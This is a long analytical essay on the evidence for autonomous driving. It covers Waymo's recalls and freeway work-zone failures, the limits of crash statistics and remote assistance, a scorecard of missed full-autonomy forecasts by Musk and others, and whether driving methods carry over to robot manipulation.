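Waymo also limits driving in bad weather, and it sometimes tightens that limit to deal with a defect. In May 2026 the company reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cameras and lasers had detected the water, so the fault was in how the car responded. NHTSA noted in its reply that Waymo restricted operations further in bad weather and updated the maps while it worked on a permanent fix. These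 changes made the service safer without improving the car's ability to deal with water.

#### Remote assistance

Waymo says its cars contact a human agent for more information in certain challenging or uncommon situations, and that this has helped the service grow safely. An outside audit found that the programme follows the industry's best practices and that the cars are still autonomous. This supports the Level 4 label, since the car does the driving even when an agent advises it.

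Crash figures for driverless cars don't show how much the software understands, because they cover the cars and their remote advisers together. If a car stops at confusing roadworks, asks an adviser whether it may pass on the left, and goes when the adviser says yes, the safe trip adds to the record even though the software did not work out the answer.

The number of requests for help per mile would show how often the software is uncertain, and it matters for the same reason that Brooks wanted the intervention rate. If a car asked for help once every 100 miles (an invented figure), Waymo's record would include 2.7 million requests. At once every 10,000 miles it would include 27,000, and the crash statistics would be the same. The federal crash data don't help either, because they don't distinguish an agent who gives advice from one who steers the car, as Teoh and colleagues point out.

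### Was the situation new?

Reliable driving on familiar streets gives little evidence of how a system copes with unfamiliar situations. Its failures can be more informative if we check, for each one, whether the system or its developers had met that kind of situation before.

#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. In a filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the company attributed this to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, and in June it recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA.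 An American recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which a company can often fix with a software update.

The update, meant to let the cars detect and avoid construction zones, went out from 16 June, and the cars returned to freeways on 25 June, according to a copy of the federal record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. But the cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

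On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones despite earlier restrictions and corrections, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets, so none of the five areas that had them still does, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. City service continues, as do freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

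On 30 November, Rivers reported that a recall over the closed lanes covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

By November, Waymo's engineers had studied this kind of closure, written a fix and judged it good enough to return to the road. Each closure looks a little different, with cones and trucks in different positions, but human drivers handle them routinely. The failures suggest that the software had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea that cones mean keep out. It may instead have recognised the closures but ranked them below some other danger, which was one of the causes Waymo gave in May.

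Several cars made the mistake together, seven of them in May and three on 5 November. Human drivers who reach the same row of cones judge it more or less separately, but Waymo cars run the same software. If one car misreads the cones, the next is likely to do the same, so several cars can make the same rare error within minutes.

None of these events appears in the crash statistics, because nobody was hit. Waymo argues that its crash rates would be higher if its cars couldn't handle the challenging situations that people meet over a lifetime of driving. The rates are good evidence about situations that lead to collisions, but they don't cover a car that drives past road workers without touching them, or one that stops at a junction and blocks it, as Waymo's cars did in a power cut in San Francisco.

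#### A police roadblock

On 6 November a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. It briefly went onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down.

This situation may well have been new to the software, since police seldom form a moving roadblock. Most people who had never seen one would still stay behind a line of police cars, because they know what police are for. So the case is a small test of what Chollet calls broad generalization, and the car failed it. But one incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and nobody has said how many other roadblocks Waymo's cars have handled correctly.

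Waymo's second November recall concerns a related problem, in which its cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. The company had no fix when Rivers reported the recall. Waymo's system includes a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, which is supposed to supply hints in situations far outside the system's usual training data. Waymo explains the model's purpose with the example of an officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The idea may still be a good one, but the recall shows that including the model did not make the cars reliable at that task.

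#### School buses and a running child

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's cars stopped but in some circumstances set off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 incidents in a letter. The rule is in every driver's handbook and the designers had plainly prepared for it, so the failure was not caused by a novel situation. Waymo responded by updating the software of every affected car.

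On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school during drop-off. The company reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo lists people suddenly appearing from behind parked cars among the situations its fleet regularly encounters. A driver can't see a child behind an SUV, but a careful one can notice the school, the crossing guard and the row of double-parked cars, and slow down before anyone appears. Crash counts can't show whether the Waymo car used good judgement and slowed enough.

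### How much of the record belongs to the learned models

Waymo's cars are not simply a large network that has watched people drive. Waymo says it has replaced many small modules with a few large learned models, and that these improve with more data and computing much as language models do. Around them it has put several other things:

- Lidar, which measures distances with lasers, so that the system need not infer them from images, and radar, which measures speed and works in fog and heavy rain.
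- The detailed maps.
- The vision-language model, which is too slow to control the car and only advises the faster networks.
- A separate safety layer, which checks each path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it.
- A learned "critic", which looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones, so that engineers can correct it.

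Waymo's safety layer makes its learned models hard to judge by themselves, because the crash record does not show how many dangerous plans the layer blocked. Human supervision makes Tesla's software hard to judge for a similar reason. But Waymo's safety layer is automated, so its contribution still counts toward what machines can do.

The road record is strong evidence that a machine can drive in a busy city at least as safely as people do. It is much weaker evidence that imitation alone or cameras alone are enough, because Waymo's cars also have other training and other sensors. Their safety layer also relies on written traffic laws, which have no equivalent in a kitchen.

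### Tesla's taxis and the Chinese services

Tesla's driverless taxis would be a purer test of learned driving, since they rely on cameras and a single end-to-end network. By October 2026 they had driven just over 3.3 million miles without supervision, in small zones. Waymo drives that far in two weeks or less.

If we borrow Waymo's benchmark as a rough guide, human drivers would have had about 0.7 crashes with a serious injury over 3.3 million miles. A record with no such crashes would therefore be weak evidence of safety. By the rule of $3/n$, it would rule out only rates above 0.91 per million miles, more than four times the human rate. Airbag crashes are more useful because they are more common. Human drivers would have had about five, and a fleet as good as Waymo's about one. Human drivers would have one or none by luck only about 3% of the time, so a count that low would be real evidence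 that Tesla's taxis are safer. But the benchmark would have to match Tesla's zones, because streets chosen for being easy would also produce a low count.

Outsiders would also have to be able to check the crash reports. Teoh and colleagues' method depends on reading a description of each incident, and Tesla redacts the details of its crashes. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to prohibit reports with fully redacted descriptions and to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. Researchers could then compare Tesla's cameras directly with Waymo's lidar, which would tell us a lot about how far learned vision can go by itself.

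In China, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide all run driverless taxis. Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, which is now more than a year ago. If the average ride was five miles (a guess), that is about 15 million miles in three months. Human drivers would have nearly 60 injury crashes over that distance at Waymo's benchmark rate. The distance is probably large enough for a good comparison, but the comparison would also need crash reports from the company and a human crash rate for the same streets, estimated as carefully as the one for Phoenix.

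### New cities, and places the cars do not go

The best evidence of generality in Waymo's record is that its injury crash rates stayed well below the benchmark as the service expanded to new cities. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and reached Austin and Atlanta later. Waymo reports 71% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in Phoenix, 65% fewer in Los Angeles, 84% fewer in Austin, 87% fewer in Atlanta and 90% fewer in San Francisco. Only Los Angeles did worse than Phoenix, whereas all the newer cities should have done much worse if the software had merely memorized Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues found a 3% excess in Austin over roughly half a million miles, but it disappeared after another 20 million miles.

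However, this transfer came only after Waymo had mapped each city, tested there in stages and judged the system ready. The figures therefore show how well the cars drive after this preparation, but not how the same software would have driven on its first day, when it would have had to rely on general ability alone. Waymo must have records of how often its test drivers took over in each new city and how quickly that number fell. If each city took much less work than the one before, that would be good evidence that the system is learning to drive in general.

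The company also decides where its cars drive, and therefore which conditions the record covers. It withdrew from freeways after the work-zone failures and pulled back from bad weather after the flood defect. Both decisions probably made people safer, but they also mean that the cars drive the fewest miles in the conditions they handle worst. From another 270 million miles in the same five cities, we would learn a good deal about deaths but almost nothing about how the cars would handle a Minneapolis winter.

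## Forecasts of full autonomy and how they turned out

Waymo's cars still drive only where the company and its regulators allow. For more than a decade, people have been predicting Level 5 cars, which would have no such limits. These forecasts are often hard to judge, because "self-driving cars by 2020" could mean a Level 5 car, driverless taxis in some cities, or driverless cars in everyday use across a country. Of these, only driverless taxis in some cities exist so far.

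### Elon Musk's dates

Musk has probably predicted a date for full autonomy more often than anyone else. The table lists his main forecasts of cars that need no driver, and one that Elluswamy made on Tesla's behalf. The horizon is the time from the statement to the target, where "this year" and "next year" mean by the end of December. The last column gives the time from the target to December 2026. Tesla has not fully reached any of these goals, so the final delays will be longer.

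| Statement | Prediction | Target | Horizon (years) | Overdue (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Cars drive 90% of miles autonomously | Sep 2016 | 3.0 | 10.3 |
| Oct 2014 | Owner can sleep until the car arrives | 2023 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Oct 2015 | Car capable of full autonomy | Oct 2018 | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | Dec 2017 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Jun 2016 | Complete autonomy, before regulators approve it | Jun 2018 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
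| May 2017 | Driver can sleep at the wheel | May 2019 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| Mar 2018 | Self-driving in "all modes of driving" | 2019 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Apr 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 | 2020 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Jan 2021 | Car drives itself more reliably than a person | 2021 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| Jul 2023 | Full self-driving, "four or five" | 2023 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
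| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | 1.2 | 1.0 (California) |
| Jul 2025 | Unsupervised driving in owners' cars, in some places | 2025 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Jan 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | 2026 | 0.9 | Due this month |
| Oct 2026 (Elluswamy) | Unsupervised driving in owners' cars, only inside Tesla's taxi zones | Second quarter of 2027 | 0.7 | Not yet due |
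| Dec 2026 | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | 2027 | 1.0 | Not yet due |

Some of these goals are vague enough that people can dispute whether they were met. Musk could say that Tesla's cars had the basic functionality for Level 5 once they could attempt city streets, though a car that needs a person to watch it isn't operating at Level 5.

From 2015 to 2017 Musk put full autonomy two or three years away, and since mid-2020 he and Elluswamy have repeatedly put it between five and fourteen months away. If these forecasts were closing in on a real date, the time remaining would fall by a year every year. Instead, the predicted date moved seven years later between July 2020 and December 2026, a period of less than six and a half years. Musk's 2014 forecast of nine years was also too short, but it is less overdue than any other he made before 2023.

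Tesla was also promising less by 2025. Lambert reports that under the October 2026 plan, owners would add their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where its taxis already run. Those taxis keep to low-speed routes and mostly avoid highways and the harder parts of town. Six weeks later, Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). He added that availability would depend on regulators, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026).

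Both 2027 forecasts could come true if the software were able to drive unsupervised anywhere but Tesla allowed it to do so only in a few zones. Outsiders could not then check whether it could drive unsupervised elsewhere, because no car would be doing so.

Musk missed all thirteen of the targets in the table that have come due. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a track record alone, by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. It gives the next target a chance of one in fifteen, or about 7%, compared with Musk's 99%. The estimate is crude, since the thirteen misses all concern the same unfinished project and the software is now far better than it was in 2016. Musk has also kept some narrower promises. Tesla released its motorway steering system in 2015, as promised, and in 2026 began slow production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering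 wheel. His dates have been unreliable mainly for targets that required removing the driver.

### Carmakers, Urmson and Brooks

Other companies made their boldest promises in 2016 and 2017, mostly for 2020 and 2021.

| Who and when | Prediction | Target | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Several autonomous models on sale | 2020 | Missed |
| Chris Urmson, 2015 | Driverless cars so common that his son needs no licence | 2020 | Missed |
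| Ford, 2016 | Level 4 cars in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Missed; Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| BMW, 2016 | Fully automated driving in production cars | 2021 | Missed; BMW sold a Level 3 feature from 2024 |
| Paul Christiano, 2016 | Driverless taxis in ten US cities (an even-odds bet) | July 2023 | Missed; Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Steven Shladover, 2016 | Cars that can drive in every situation | About 2075 | Open |
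| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Missed; its Cruise taxis opened in 2022 and have since closed |
| RethinkX, 2017 | Self-driving cars cover 95% of US car miles | 2030 | Far off course |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | Taxis that go door to door in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo's came about eight years early, with remote help |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly right |
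| Chris Urmson, 2019 | Tens of thousands of driverless cars | 2024 | Missed |
| Chris Urmson, 2019 | Driverless cars phased in | 2049 to 2069 | Open |
| S&P Global Mobility, 2023 | No widespread autonomy | Before 2033 | On course |

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) tracks twenty forecasts that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, even late. The research firm RethinkX made the most extreme forecast in the table, according to Automotive Fleet's *Self-Driving EVs Will Dominate Roads by 2030* (2017). Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026 total less than 0.01% of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. By September 2023, S&P Global Mobility expected no widespread autonomy for a decade, according to Automotive Fleet's *New Forecast on Widespread Autonomous Technology by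 2033* (2023).

Shladover, who had researched automated driving for decades at the University of California, Berkeley, was much more cautious. Nobody will be able to check his predicted date for Level 5 for a long time, but he was right that it would not arrive within a few years.

Urmson's "30 to 50 years" is harder to classify. Brooks took it as a forecast for Level 5, while a reader of his blog took it as the time driverless cars would need to spread. The reader also quoted Urmson as saying in 2019 that tens of thousands of such cars would be on the road within five years. Brooks replied that there would not be tens of thousands without safety drivers by 2020 or 2021.

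Waymo's whole driverless fleet was 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, which supports Brooks on the numbers. Urmson was wrong about the tens of thousands, but the small deployments he predicted did happen. The reader has the better case about what the phrase means, because Urmson had said that the phasing-in would follow those small deployments. It is too early to judge the 30 to 50 years on either reading.

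Brooks has scored his own predictions every year since 2018, which few forecasters do. Most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, and it counts as correct even if the event never happens. A list of these predictions can show that Brooks was not too pessimistic, but not that he got the timing right.

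In mid-2026 Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct eighteen months early, and explained why in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten during 2026, so it would have to quintuple in 2027 to reach 50. Waymo reached 15 metropolitan areas by November, so it would now have to more than triple in a year, which is still very unlikely.

Brooks's door-to-door prediction fared worse. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had described, eight years ahead of his date. He does not fully count it, because remote workers sometimes tell the cars what to do. The companies don't publish how often this happens, but he says the common belief is every few miles. Level 4 allows such advice, so by the usual standard Brooks was wrong. His objection matters more for judging how much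 the software can do by itself.

One of his open predictions would test that fairly well. He expects no driverless taxi service to cover every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York, before 2035. Such a service could not avoid the difficult streets and would face snow in Cambridgeport.

### Surveys, forecasting sites and a bet

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed the industry every two years since 2021. In the latest round, reported in *Where to next?*, experts' expected date for large-scale worldwide use of robotaxis moved from 2029 to 2030. The date for pilots of private cars with Level 4 city driving moved from 2030 to 2032, and the date for driverless trucks from 2031 to 2032. The survey covered 91 decision-makers in January 2025, 43 from the European Union, 35 from North America and 13 from Asia, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes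 autonomous technology is developing rapidly*.

Forecast dates had already slipped by two or three years in the 2023 round, according to McKinsey's *What is a self-driving car?*. Experts expected private Level 4 city driving to be seven years away in 2023, and still expected it to be seven years away in 2025. Their forecast for robotaxis at scale moved from six years away to five. In 2023, 52% thought the mass market for private cars would move to Level 3 or higher. Now only 39% think it will do so by 2035, and 49% expect it to settle on advanced Level 2.

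At the end of 2015, zavaindar (2015) asked *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions. The 198 forecasters gave it a 35% chance. The missed deadline alone doesn't prove poor judgement, since events with a 35% chance usually don't happen. But eight years after the deadline there is still no such car, which suggests that 35% was much too high.

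Around September 2025, 216 forecasters on a later Metaculus question about when each SAE level will be "developed and commercially available" gave a median date of August 2029 for Level 5. This is hard to reconcile with the McKinsey result, because a Level 5 car could do everything that a Level 4 car does. Both groups could be right only if Level 5 reached the public first in some other form, such as a taxi. In *When will self-driving taxis be available to Metaculus users?* (isinlor and casens, 2020), forecasters put the arrival of driverless taxis at October 2026 for any company and June 2027 for Tesla.

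A panel of AI experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast that 20% of rideshare trips would be autonomous by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. In *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence*, Goldman Sachs estimates that autonomous vehicles will have about 8% of the US market in 2030, with 35,000 vehicles. At the same number of trips per vehicle, a 20% share would require about 87,500.

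Waymo's fleet alone would have to grow by about 67% a year to reach 35,000 vehicles by the end of 2030, and to more than double every year to reach 87,500. Its two recalls covered 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 and 4,488 in November, which implies growth of roughly 43% a year. The panel's figure looks high, although five months is a short period to extrapolate from and rivals will add cars too.

The wording of the panel's questions can also mislead. A critic responding to *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, pointed out that one question asked experts what share of the panel would choose each scenario of AI progress. The institute then reported the answers as probabilities. Experts who expected 30% of their colleagues to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether they were barely confident or nearly certain of that share. The rideshare question avoids this problem because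 it asks about a real-world quantity.

Wording has an even larger effect in surveys of AI researchers. Korzekwa and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of automating every occupation until 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that respondents were reacting to the phrasing. Driving is one of the possible tasks, so the first answer implies at least a 50% chance that machines will be able to outdrive people by 2047, though not that such cars will be on sale.

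In 2022, John Carmack, a programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, and Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, bet $10,000 for charity on whether Level 5 cars will be "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. Carmack bet that they will. Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* defines major cities as any of the ten most populous in the United States and requires the car to drive under all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies.

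The two sides could still disagree about bad weather. SAE lets a Level 5 car pull over when a typical driver could not reasonably continue, such as in a white-out, but the bet allows this only if the storm counts as an emergency. Waymo already carries passengers in several of the ten cities, but its cars are Level 4, so Carmack has not won the bet, which has about three years left to run.

Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov refuses to give a date for Level 5. Waymo can earn money from taxis that don't drive in bad weather, so it has much less reason to promise Level 5 than a carmaker that has used that promise to sell private cars.

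### Why the optimists missed

A single flawless demonstration is weak evidence of how often a system fails. In June 2025 a Tesla drove itself about 15 miles from the company's Austin factory to a buyer's home with nobody aboard, as Musk had promised. Tesla then switched the car back to the supervised version of its software. Software that made one serious mistake every 1,000 miles on average would complete 98.5% of such trips without a serious mistake, but it would make about twelve a year for an owner who drove 12,000 miles.

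Musk recognized this problem in 2017, when he said that the hard part was getting beyond 99.9% reliability, because nobody would fall asleep in a car that crashed once in a thousand trips. He apparently underestimated how long it would take to achieve the remaining reliability, a process Karpathy calls the "march of nines".

It was easy to underestimate how much improvement was still needed, because a car could give a smooth ride and still be far more dangerous than a human driver. In 2019 Uber was aiming for one intervention by its safety drivers every 13 miles and was well short of that. If only one intervention in a thousand had prevented an injury crash (an invented figure), a car that met the target would still have had one every 13,000 miles without its safety driver. That is about twenty times the rate in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which is about one every 265,000 miles.

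Companies also gain from predicting that autonomy will arrive soon. Tesla has sold its driving software on the promise of autonomy since 2016, and Ehsan argues that autonomy supports much of its $1.68 trillion market value. Investors sued over Musk's schedule, but a US judge dismissed the case in 2024, agreeing with Tesla that his statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

Musk often adds that regulators may cause delays. Regulation explains part of the delay in California, where, according to Lambert, Tesla keeps safety drivers because it does not want to give the state the data required for driverless cars. It doesn't explain why the taxis avoid the harder parts of town elsewhere. Musk told shareholders in December that Tesla must "be careful about the expansion", which suggests that the company doesn't yet trust the system everywhere.

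Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Metaculus forecasters and Christiano, who had nothing to sell, also overestimated the speed of progress. They may have relied on company announcements. At the height of the excitement, the investor Gene Munster took recent announcements as a sign that the "inevitable transition" was speeding up, although he allowed that it might take longer than industry leaders hoped (Munster, 2017, *Here's When Having a Self-Driving Car Will Be a Normal Thing*).

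High costs have also caused some of the delay. Experts in the latest McKinsey survey named them as the biggest obstacle, ahead of liability and regulation, and estimated that city robotaxis need more than $3 billion of investment in software. Part of that money goes toward handling rare situations and proving that the car can handle them, so the cost partly reflects how hard it is to make the cars capable enough. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) acknowledges that earlier timelines were "overly optimistic", and the forum expects large numbers of robotaxis in only 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035.

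### Where the pessimists were wrong

Sceptics who doubted that driverless taxis would come soon were also wrong. In May 2019 Brooks pointed out that no experimental service on public roads had operated without safety staff, and he doubted that autonomous cars would arrive in the next few years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix the following year. Brooks had imagined a taxi that needed no outside help. Waymo limited the task by choosing and mapping its service areas and keeping people on call, then made the car good enough for that task. The optimists wrongly expected the remaining limits to disappear soon.

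Forecasters of driving overestimated progress, but forecasters of AI in general have recently underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public, but AI experts underestimated it too. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

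The largest miss was on unsolved mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did somewhat better, but still gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

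Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the 2025 FrontierMath result was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on several other tests, though their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. Todd agrees that forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far.

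Todd found that leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Assuming that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked well. The same rule fails badly for cars. In July 2020 Musk said the basic functionality for Level 5 was five months away. Tesla still tells its customers to supervise 77 months later, about fifteen times as long as he estimated.

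Part of the difference probably comes from what people were forecasting. A model that solves 94% of a set of mathematics problems has an excellent score, and its mistakes hurt nobody, but a car that handles 94% of junctions still needs a driver. A model also needs to find a proof only once, and a computer can check it, whereas a car has to drive correctly on nearly every trip, and showing that it does takes a huge number of miles.

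AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem about 28 years before researchers' median date, while Level 5 is more than eight years behind Musk's 2015 forecast. Predicting progress in either mathematics or driving from the pace of the other would have been badly wrong. The long delay in driving is therefore weak evidence that other abilities are far off, and rapid progress on benchmarks is weak evidence that a Level 5 car is close.

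## Tests of whether driving methods carry over to robots, and general models to driving

Progress in one field is a poor guide to progress in another, so the claim that driving ability carries over to other physical work needs a direct test. The simplest would train two copies of a robot's network in the same way, except that one also learns from driving, and compare their success rates. A few research groups have run similar experiments. Their results depend heavily on how much driving has in common with manipulation by hands or grippers.

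### Driving and manipulation compared

| Feature | Driving | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of controls | Two: steering and acceleration | Seven for a simple arm, 31 for one current humanoid |
| Physical contact | Touching anything but the road is a failure | Touching things is the job |
| Fixed rules | Traffic law, lanes and standard signs | Few written rules, and every household differs |
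| Recorded human action | Cars log the driver's exact commands | People must operate robots remotely or wear cameras |
| Cost of a mistake | Often immediate and irreversible | Often small and correctable, but not always |

*Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) gives the example of a driving network that takes in about two billion tokens, the small pieces of data a network processes, and puts out two, the next steering command and the next acceleration. In *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024) controlled a robot arm with seven numbers, three to move the hand, three to turn it and one to work the gripper. Unitree's H2 humanoid has 31 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements, according to a *Media Monitor* digest (2026) of robotics news.

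If each control had only ten settings, a car would have 100 possible actions at any moment, the arm ten million and the humanoid $10^{31}$. These counts exaggerate the difference, because joints usually move together in a small number of useful patterns. But a robot's policy has to learn those patterns, whereas a car's designers built the equivalent coordination into the steering wheel and pedals.

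Contact makes it harder to predict what an action will do. A car's position one second from now depends mostly on its present speed and direction, but what happens to a wet glass when a robot picks it up depends on friction, weight and grip force, which a camera can't measure directly.

The biggest practical difference between driving and robot manipulation may be in the data. A car can record its driver's steering and pedal commands, which are the same commands a driving policy has to produce. Nothing records the force of each finger when a person washes a pan, and a robot's fingers are different anyway. Yang and colleagues spent eight hours collecting 400 demonstrations by operating their robot arms remotely. By Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving a day, Tesla's cars generate more than 1.4 million hours of examples in the same eight hours.

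### Levine's case that robots will spread faster

The last row of the table favours robots. Sergey Levine, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the robot-software company Physical Intelligence, emphasised this advantage in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Patel asked him why household robots wouldn't repeat the history of self-driving cars, which gave impressive demonstrations many years before the public could ride in them.

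Levine first said that when Google started its self-driving project in 2009, engineers could build a perception system good enough for a demonstration, but it would fail in new situations. Learned perception now generalises much better. He pointed out that this makes 2025 a better year to start than 2009, but does not make robotics easier than driving.

He then granted that manipulation is in some ways "a much, much harder problem", but argued that developers can start with less skill at it. Nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone, but many parents would let a child try washing dishes unsupervised. A robot that folds a shirt badly can fold it again, which finishes the job and gives it an example of how to avoid the mistake. Drivers rarely get that chance, because the mistake may be a collision.

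Some mistakes are too dangerous to learn from, and for these Levine relies on common sense, meaning reasonable guesses about things the robot has never experienced. A model trained on text and images can work out what may happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign, which no self-driving car could have done in 2009.

People can teach a robot while working alongside it. Physical Intelligence found that once its model was good enough, spoken instructions such as "put the cup in the sink" were useful training data, as were demonstrations by remote control. A robot might start by making coffee and later run the coffee shop. Levine's median estimate for a robot that can run a household by itself was five years, or about 2030.

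The argument about correcting mistakes is strong. A robot that does 200 small jobs a day and gets 1% of them wrong fails twice a day, which few households would put up with. If it notices and fixes 95% of those failures, it leaves only one uncorrected every ten days. Correction has then raised its reliability from 99% to 99.95%, more than one of Karpathy's nines, without improving its first attempts.

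That works only if the robot notices the mistake. A badly folded shirt is easy to see, but meat left out of the fridge for too long looks much like safe meat. Levine agrees that some manipulation is safety-critical, and a robot that runs a whole house will encounter hot oil, medicines and small children. Robots may therefore do the easy jobs soon but take much longer to run a whole house.

Driving systems could also be released early and improve through use. Drivers correct supervised systems in more than a million cars, and those systems still need supervision. Robots have an advantage here, because a person can refold a robot's badly folded shirt an hour later but has to correct a car within a second or two. Still, the history of driver assistance shows that releasing a system early doesn't guarantee it will soon work without supervision.

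Levine also doesn't know how much data a capable robot needs. He estimated that his company's robot dataset was ten to a hundred times smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text. His company sells the technology he was forecasting, so his dates deserve the same caution as carmakers' dates.

Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that 16,500 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up 347% in a year. That is more than three times the number of cars in Waymo's driverless fleet. But most humanoids are research machines, showpieces or in early use in factories and warehouses, so the shipments are much better evidence of demand for the hardware than of what the robots can do on their own.

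Levine expects robots to benefit from better learned perception and from models with general knowledge. He treats the history of self-driving as an objection to answer, and his argument does not depend on driving having gone well. Musk's argument depends on driving itself having produced much of what a robot needs.

### What Tesla has shown with Optimus

Tesla has the best opportunity to prove Musk right, since it builds both the cars and the robot. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, presented at a computer-vision workshop in October, Elluswamy (2025) said that the company's self-driving technology "transfers most seamlessly" to other robots. The evidence was video generated by a network that Tesla had trained to predict what a car's cameras would see next, given recent images and an action. Tesla's engineers can use this network to test driving software in closed loop. After they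 added some data from the Optimus robot, the same network generated video of the robot walking through a Tesla factory, and the view changed correctly when the chosen action was to go left or right.

The June 2026 talk offered the same kind of evidence, with more generated video of a walking robot. Elluswamy also described cars, Optimus and a "digital Optimus" that operates a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard as forms of one kind of machine. Tesla's Daniel Kurek similarly described large models that use camera pixels to control the movement of wheeled and legged robots in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, the abstract for a December 2025 talk.

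Walking through a factory is the part of a humanoid's work that most resembles driving, so the videos support Kendall's narrower claim about navigation more than Musk's. Predicting images is also a different task from deciding what to do. Neither of Elluswamy's talks compared a robot policy trained with car data to one trained without it, so neither showed how much that data contributed.

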